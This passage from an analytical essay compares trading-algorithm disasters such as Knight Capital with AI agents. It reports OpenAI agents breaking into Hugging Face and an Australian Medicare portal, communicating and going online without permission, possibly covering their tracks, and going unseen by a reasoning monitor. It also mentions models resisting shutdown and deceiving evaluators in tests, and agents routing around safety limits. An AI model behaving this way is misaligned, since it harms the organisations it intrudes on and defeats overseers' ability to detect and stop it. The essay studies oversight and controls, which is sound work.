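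The other intrusion happened first but took longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and e-mailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September.

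| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI learned of it | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Delay before OpenAI learned | 8 or 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| Further delay before it told them | About a day | About 29 days |

Knight's staff noticed their problem in about five minutes, partly because a stock market shows every trade to both sides and publishes the price. By contrast, access to a server may leave only a log entry and can go unnoticed for weeks if nobody checks.

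### Hiding, or nobody looking

Most of the published evidence on the Hugging Face breach suggests that nobody was watching the agents. OpenAI had monitoring software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the agents were not disguising their reasoning well enough to evade a monitor. However, OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from this incident, which weakens the claim.

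OpenAI staff had also seen signs without understanding them. In late May, about seven weeks before the alert, an internal team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI lost most of the time working out what its staff had found, much as Knight did.

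OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight had no rule of this kind. Thirty minutes is short compared with seven weeks, but it would be far too long for a fault like Knight's, which could have cost about $300 million in that time.

The agents' unauthorised communication is harder to classify. It was secret in a loose sense, because OpenAI did not know how extensive it was. But the agents used it to share discoveries and divide up work, which would have been useful to them even if OpenAI had been reading every message, so by the test above it was not concealment. Hiding from people is also not among the four patterns of behaviour that OpenAI lists as contributing to the incident.

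OpenAI's agents may still have hidden some of their activity, since the Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) refers readers to a report that rogue OpenAI agents had covered up their tracks. Outside investigators haven't settled why detection was late. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. That period ended six days before the alert, so the explanation for the late detection is mostly OpenAI's own. Either explanation embarrasses the company, so it is hard to guess which one its account might favour.

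The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had less reason to hide. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review earlier activity. That review covered billions of runs, and the record of this one was still there in August, so the agent had not erased it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion. The government later published the 18 recommendations from its own review but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog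 that cites the Guardian.

Both cases are limited as evidence in the same way. A review of old records finds only the intrusions that left records. If an agent had successfully hidden one, it would be missing from the list, and agents would still appear not to hide intrusions. The known incidents show that long delays can happen without concealment, but they are weak evidence of how often agents conceal things.

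### The month before OpenAI told Australia

OpenAI staff knew about the Medicare intrusion for about 29 days before they told Services Australia. They e-mailed an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for another day and a half. OpenAI said in the e-mail that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, the company's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the e-mail understated what had happened.

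None of this establishes concealment. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better. There is no sign that it profited from the delay as Everbright did. But the effect on Services Australia was much the same as if someone had hidden the intrusion, because for a month the agency could not fix a weakness it did not know about.

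In November the Australian government accepted all of the review's recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, is more cautious and asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. Such a rule could remove most of the 29 days, but it would not shorten the 54 days before OpenAI knew. If the time limit runs only from when a company discovers an incident, the rule also gives companies a reason not to look too hard for incidents. The review also recommended options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which might restore some of the incentive to look if it applied to companies that had not monitored their agents.

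## The argument from trading failures to AI agents

Writers on AI and on autonomous weapons have used Knight and the Flash Crash as warnings about fast machines in general. In numbered steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine with delegated authority can ruin its owner before the owner's organisation responds.
2. This requires neither bad intent nor concealment.
3. AI agents resemble such machines in speed, authority and access.
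4. Human supervision alone is therefore not enough, and owners need automatic limits in place beforehand.

Some people go further and conclude that these cases should make us think a catastrophe from *misaligned* AI (AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user) is more likely. That conclusion needs extra support, because none of the four steps concerns what an AI system is trying to do.

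### Who argues from these cases

In *Superintelligence*, a book about the prospect of AI far more capable than people, Bostrom (2014) draws three lessons from the 2010 Flash Crash. First, simple programs can interact in unexpected ways. Second, a competent person can give a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, and the program will keep following the instruction after the assumption has failed. In the crash, the assumption was that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. Third, automated systems need "pre-installed and automatically executing safety functionality", because the events were too fast for human supervision.

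Bostrom's last lesson is close to the argument's fourth step, but he doesn't draw the stronger conclusion. He calls the episode a digression and says the threat it posed was "fundamentally different" from the one he expects from superintelligence.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, applies the trading cases to weapons that choose their own targets. AI and Faith's review of his book on these weapons explains that the two are comparable because both trading programs and autonomous weapons compete at high speed in complex environments that nobody controls. Scharre also uses the metaphor of a "runaway gun", which Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) describes as a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the shooter releases the trigger.

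The metaphor of a runaway gun fits Knight's router, with one difference. A runaway gun stops when its ammunition runs out, so the size of its magazine limits the damage. Knight's router had no such built-in limit and could have kept trading until the firm's credit ran out. Giving an AI agent a separate account with $500 in it sets such a limit.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) makes a related argument about AI models. It proposes a plan for companies whose models prove dangerous after release, and one difficulty it lists is that "automated systems can fail rapidly". The computer scientist Michael Wellman makes a more modest case for studying finance. He told the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, that he hopes experience with today's autonomous agents will provide lessons to apply "when the superintelligence comes along".

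### Bad management or a limit on control

One objection to using Knight as evidence is that it lacked controls the law already required, so its loss may show only what happens to a badly managed firm. A working $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares would probably have stopped the router within seconds.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a general version of this view. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute (unrelated to Knight Capital), that people can control AI with methods like those that already work for other technology. Their examples include circuit breakers and "least privilege", the security principle of giving a program access only to what its task requires. They cite the Flash Crash as a case where regulators responded to a new danger with new curbs on trading. They say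 that few tasks need superhuman speed, and that for those, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers are good at building narrow automatic tools while people keep control of the whole system.

This objection is right about Knight, but it does little to weaken the numbered argument. The claim is that a machine *can* ruin its owner, and one badly managed firm is enough to establish that. If Knight failed because it had no automatic limit, its failure also supports the conclusion that firms need one. The objection weakens the stronger conclusion much more, because that conclusion needs some evidence that well-run organisations can't control fast machines, and Knight doesn't provide any.

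HanMag is a better example of a loss that happened too fast for a reasonable response to prevent. The Korean broker shut its system down after 143 seconds, and few organisations could have acted much faster, but it still lost more than twice its equity. However, this failure also involved a missing limit, since a simple price check would have blocked offers at less than a fiftieth of the market price.

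Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they predict that organisations will install the controls they need. They expect this to happen largely through market forces, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", with regulation filling the gaps. But Knight lost a third of its equity despite having a strong commercial incentive to avoid such a loss. Regulation didn't prevent it either, neither the curbs that followed the Flash Crash nor the market access rule, which had been in force for a year.

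Another argument is that a system must prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Knight's router had handled customers' orders for years, but that record covered only the conditions it had encountered, none of which had triggered the defective code.

Later cases are more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Cancelled trades saved Goldman from most of the cost of its options error, blocked and suspended orders protected Citigroup, and each bank lost less than $50 million. Knight was also subject to market discipline, losing its independence within a year, but such discipline works only if the owner bears most of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge an exception for a company so large that its failure would hurt everyone else, such as one whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device.

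### Ruin without intent

A machine can ruin its owner without having any goals, as Knight's router did. Automatic limits would therefore still be needed even if misalignment were solved. An agent whose goals matched its owner's exactly could still act on a wrong price, or keep following an instruction after the reason for it had gone.

These trading failures are weak evidence of how a system that pursues a goal would behave if somebody tried to stop it, because a router that repeats an error is not pursuing a goal.

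### How an AI agent differs from a router

The claim that AI agents resemble Knight's router is the most doubtful step in the argument. Agents are less dangerous than the router in some respects and more dangerous in others.

| | Knight's router | An AI agent | Effect on the danger from agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1,500 executions a second | Often seconds per action | Lower |
| Channels | Orders to trading venues | Possibly e-mail, web browsing, payments and code | Higher |
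| Function | Filling customers' orders | Whatever its user asks for | Higher |
| Measure of loss | Money | Money, deleted data, leaked secrets or injury | Higher |
| Response to a block | None | May stop, ask for help or try another route | Could go either way |
| Explanation of its actions | Error messages that few staff could interpret | Plain language, sometimes wrong | Probably lower |
| Number of owners affected | One firm | Possibly every user of the same model | Higher |

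An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 270 actions in 45 minutes. Knight's router made 4 million executions in that time, so matching it would take nearly 15,000 such agents. But a slower pace limits losses only if each action is small, and the bot Lobstar Wilde gave away everything it had in a single transfer. An agent that can write code can also start an ordinary program that runs as fast as any router.

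The router's error was easy to define because its function was narrow, and it should never have traded more shares than a customer ordered. If a company asks an agent to tidy up its customer database, deleting 10,000 records might be correct if they are duplicates, while deleting 50 might be a disaster if they belong to the company's largest customers. A limit of 1,000 deletions would block the useful work and allow the disaster. Automatic limits are therefore harder to design for agents, and some of the damage may be impossible to quantify.

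An agent that can act through several channels is harder to block than the router, which had only one kind of action and did not search for others. If the control on each channel works 99 percent of the time and the controls fail independently, a harmful action gets through a single channel 1 percent of the time. An agent that tries ten channels gets through at least one of them about 10 percent of the time, since 0.99¹⁰ is roughly 0.90.

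An agent may work around a safety limit without any hostility. When an agent has been told to finish a task and one tool returns an error, the user often wants it to try another, and the agent may not distinguish a broken tool from a deliberate limit. In some tests, AI models have gone further and interfered with attempts to shut them down. But adaptability could also reduce losses. An agent that noticed it had bought 400 shares for a customer who wanted 300 might stop and report the problem, which Knight's router could not have done.

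Shared models could turn one error into many. Common Dreams says the difference between human and algorithmic error is like that "between mailing a letter and tweeting", because a single targeting algorithm could control weapons across a continent. Defense One (2015) imagines autonomous weapons that perform perfectly 99.99 percent of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each making one decision a day. If their errors are independent, about one weapon makes a mistake on a typical day. If they share a flaw that appears on one day in 10,000, nothing goes wrong for about 27 years on average, and then all 10,000 make the same mistake at once. The average number of errors is the same, but an organisation that can handle one mistake a day might not be able to handle 10,000 at once.

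### How much authority agents have in finance

A dangerous agent can ruin a firm only if the firm gives it authority. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (November 2026) reported that human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. The traders have an interest in saying so, but they are also well placed to know how much their firms delegate. Their worry about rogue agents also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

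Private investors are moving faster. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* reports that the online broker Moomoo introduced trading by AI agents in April 2026, and that its American chief executive estimated agents could execute some 20 percent of its volume by the end of the year. He is promoting a product, so his estimate may be optimistic. The article also describes a 19-year-old who uses an agent to copy large options trades and says he turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months. His success is weak evidence that the strategy works, since people whose agents lost their savings are less likely to talk about it.

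CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* is a commentary by a hydrologist who had never traded before but used an AI coding agent to build a system that connects to three exchanges and trades around the clock without supervision. It quotes an April assessment by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that the financial system had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly". The hydrologist complains that regulators are watching banks while thousands of individuals build similar systems on the same few models.

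These accounts are compatible, because agents seem to have a lot of authority over small sums and little over large ones. An agent can ruin a person who has $8,000, much as the router nearly ruined Knight, but the loss would hardly affect anyone else. For now, the resemblance to Knight is a better argument for limits on individual accounts than for a forecast that an agent will soon destroy a large financial firm. Agents trading alike across thousands of small accounts would be a different danger, closer to the Flash Crash.

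### Human approval or automatic limits

Scharre and Bostrom seem to draw opposite conclusions from the trading cases. Scharre's answer in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a Center for a New American Security paper, is always to keep humans "in the loop", according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think*. Bostrom wants safeguards that don't depend on people at the critical moment.

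Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish systems that wait for a person's approval from systems that run until a person stops them. If a weapon fires only after somebody approves the shot, a slow person delays the shot. Knight's router kept trading until somebody stopped it, so every minute of delay cost about $10 million on average. Approval in advance is itself a kind of automatic limit, because the system can't act faster than people approve its actions. The case against relying on human supervision applies mainly when people have to watch a running system and interrupt it.

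Approval in advance has its own weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person who has to review every decision will usually end up as a "rubber stamp", or that a competitor with a less safe system will win the business. Citigroup's trader, who dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, is an example of the first problem. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bostrom about almost everything to do with superintelligence, yet all three favour automatic safeguards, so the argument's fourth step doesn't depend on which side is right.

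O'Brien and colleagues propose limits on how many outputs a model can produce in an hour, along with shutdown procedures that specify in advance what triggers a shutdown and who can order it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company removes such a safeguard by mistake when it raises its hourly request limit because users have asked for more. The old limit had forced autonomous agents built on the model to stop several minutes into each hour. With the higher limit, the agents become useful, and some people use them to destabilise a small country's government, which the company learns about from journalists.

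Knight's programmers made a similar mistake when they moved the counting function without checking what would happen to Power Peg. In the scenario, the company restores the limit but exempts customers it has already approved as critical to safety, such as emergency services, so a false alarm does less harm. However, the proposal works only while the company controls access to its model, so it can't protect against a model that anyone can download and run.

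The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests circuit breakers for war, which would automatically restrict military AI when fighting passed a set level of intensity and give commanders time to think. The comparison with markets is weaker here because nobody can pause both armies the way an exchange can pause every trader at once. A country that restricted only its own weapons might be at a disadvantage just as the fighting got worse, so it would be tempted to set the threshold too high to matter. The idea seems more promising as part of an agreement between opponents.

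### The failures nobody hears about

Knight is famous because it lost so much money. If an automatic limit had stopped the router after one second, the fault would probably have been recorded only in an internal log. This selection for large losses affects any estimate of how often a machine ruins its owner, but not the claim that one can, which needs only one example.

Suppose 100 faults each lose $10 million a minute, and newspapers report only losses above $10 million. Automatic limits stop 95 of the faults after five seconds, when each has lost less than $1 million. The other five run for 45 minutes. The average fault lasts about two minutes and 20 seconds, but newspaper readers hear only about the five that lasted 45 minutes and might wrongly conclude that automatic limits never work.

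The famous trading failures are therefore a poor *reference class*, meaning a set of past cases used to estimate how likely or severe a new kind of event is. The Chicago Fed's interviews after Knight's fault are more useful because they weren't limited to disasters. Runaway programs were common, and most evidently did not destroy the firm, since it was still operating when interviewed. The interviews have the opposite bias, because they could not include firms that runaway programs had destroyed.

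Missing cases could make AI agents look either harder or easier to control than they are. Companies have little reason to publicise small errors that their controls caught, but some serious incidents may also have gone unnoticed. Counting the known incidents can't show which effect is larger.

### Why Knight's loss does not imply a 98 percent chance of failure

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, try to calculate a failure probability from Knight's loss. They start from a formula for the expected loss, which is the average loss over many decisions or installations, including those where nothing goes wrong:

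expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, A, which ranges from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average cost when harm occurs. In the paper's example of an automated lending system, 3 percent of decisions involve a failure, 85 percent of failures cause harm, and the average harm costs $50,000. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per decision. If human reviewers catch all but 15 percent of the failures, the expected loss falls to $225.

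The formula is useful because it separates the chance of a failure from the chance that nobody stops it. The trouble comes when Srivastava and Sah apply it to Knight. They put the early figure for the loss, $440 million, on the left-hand side, 0.9 for the chance that a failure causes harm, and $500 million for its severity:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

Solving this gives P(F) ≈ 0.98, which they interpret as near-certain failure each time Knight installed software. But the $440 million is Knight's loss in one disaster, not its average loss per installation.

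Suppose the same method were applied to a fire that does $440,000 of damage to a $500,000 house. Dividing the damage by the value of the house gives 88 percent, which measures how bad the fire was, not how likely the house was to catch fire. If firefighters had arrived sooner and limited the damage to $50,000, the method would give 10 percent, although the chance of a fire starting would have been the same.

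The answer also depends heavily on the assumed severity. Srivastava and Sah use $500 million, which they describe as an estimate of Knight's maximum exposure, although the formula requires an average. The table keeps their value of 0.9 and changes the other inputs.

| Loss | Assumed severity | Implied probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| $440 million | $500 million | 0.98 |
| $460 million | $500 million | 1.02 |
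| $460 million | $1 billion | 0.51 |
| $460 million | $6.65 billion | 0.08 |

Knight's final loss gives a probability above one, which is impossible. Using the full value of the unwanted positions as the maximum exposure gives 8 percent. None of these figures is an estimate of how often Knight's installations failed.

To estimate that, we would need to know how many times Knight installed comparable software without a disaster. If it had done so 999 times, the failure rate would be about one in 1,000, and the expected loss per installation would be 0.001 × 0.9 × $500 million, or $450,000. We can't infer the failure rate from Knight's case alone. People study the case only because the installation failed, and they would do so whether the true rate was one in ten or one in 10,000.

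The missing number affects whether oversight is worth its cost. Srivastava and Sah suggest that oversight costing $1 million to $5 million a year would easily pay for itself at a firm like Knight. They assume it would cut the chance of a failure causing harm from 0.9 to 0.15. If one installation in 1,000 fails, a firm that installs software 100 times a year would save an average of $37.5 million a year. A firm that installs it ten times a year would save $3.75 million, and might reasonably hesitate over the more expensive controls.

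They present Knight as an illustration and leave proper testing to later work. They also concede that heavy automation may have discouraged Knight from testing its software, which would mean the formula's first two terms are not independent. The study they recommend would cover more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and would count the deployments the incidents came from. It would also need records of near misses, which aviation collects through confidential reports. Such a study would be far more informative than another calculation based on Knight's loss.

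### What Knight is evidence for

Although Knight can't supply a failure rate, it can still be evidence for some claims about AI. The test is whether the case is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The *likelihood ratio* measures this, and Bayes' rule gives its effect on the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Knight's failure is weak evidence on whether advanced AI systems will be seriously misaligned. Knight lost its money because of old code, a reused flag and a server that a technician missed. Those errors were about as likely in 2012 whether or not AI systems later turn out to be misaligned, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Somebody who thought the probability of misalignment was 10 percent before hearing about Knight should still think it is about 10 percent. Knight does show that skilled programmers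 can overlook serious flaws, which might justify a ratio slightly above one, but even 1.05 would raise the probability only to 10.4 percent.

Knight is better evidence for a different claim, that organisations are bad at stopping fast systems. Suppose 30 percent of serious faults run for 45 minutes or more if the claim is true, and 5 percent if it is false. Observing a randomly chosen fault that ran that long would then multiply the odds of the claim by six. Someone who began with a 20 percent belief in it, or odds of 0.25 to 1, would end with odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent.

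Knight was not randomly chosen, though. Suppose it was the most famous of 20 serious faults. The chance that at least one of the 20 runs for 45 minutes is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or almost 100 percent, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from six to about 1.6, so the 20 percent belief rises only to 28 percent instead of 60. The inputs are all invented, but the difference shows how much the selection of cases matters.

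Knight therefore slightly supports the stronger conclusion. A catastrophe from misalignment requires both a misaligned system and a failure to stop it. In the example, taking account of Knight raises the average chance that a serious fault runs for 45 minutes from 10 to 12 percent. If the chance of misalignment stays at 10 percent, and people stop a misaligned system about as slowly as a faulty router, the chance that both conditions hold rises from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. The whole increase comes from the difficulty of stopping a fast system. Anyone who already knew that organisations respond slowly should adjust even less, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

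Better evidence about misalignment has to come from AI systems themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects the idea that AI is a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Tests in which models deceive their evaluators or resist being shut down are much more direct evidence on this dispute than Knight's losses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they think developers can detect and correct it as an engineering problem. How much those tests should change estimates of the risk depends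 on how often a basically safe model would behave the same way.
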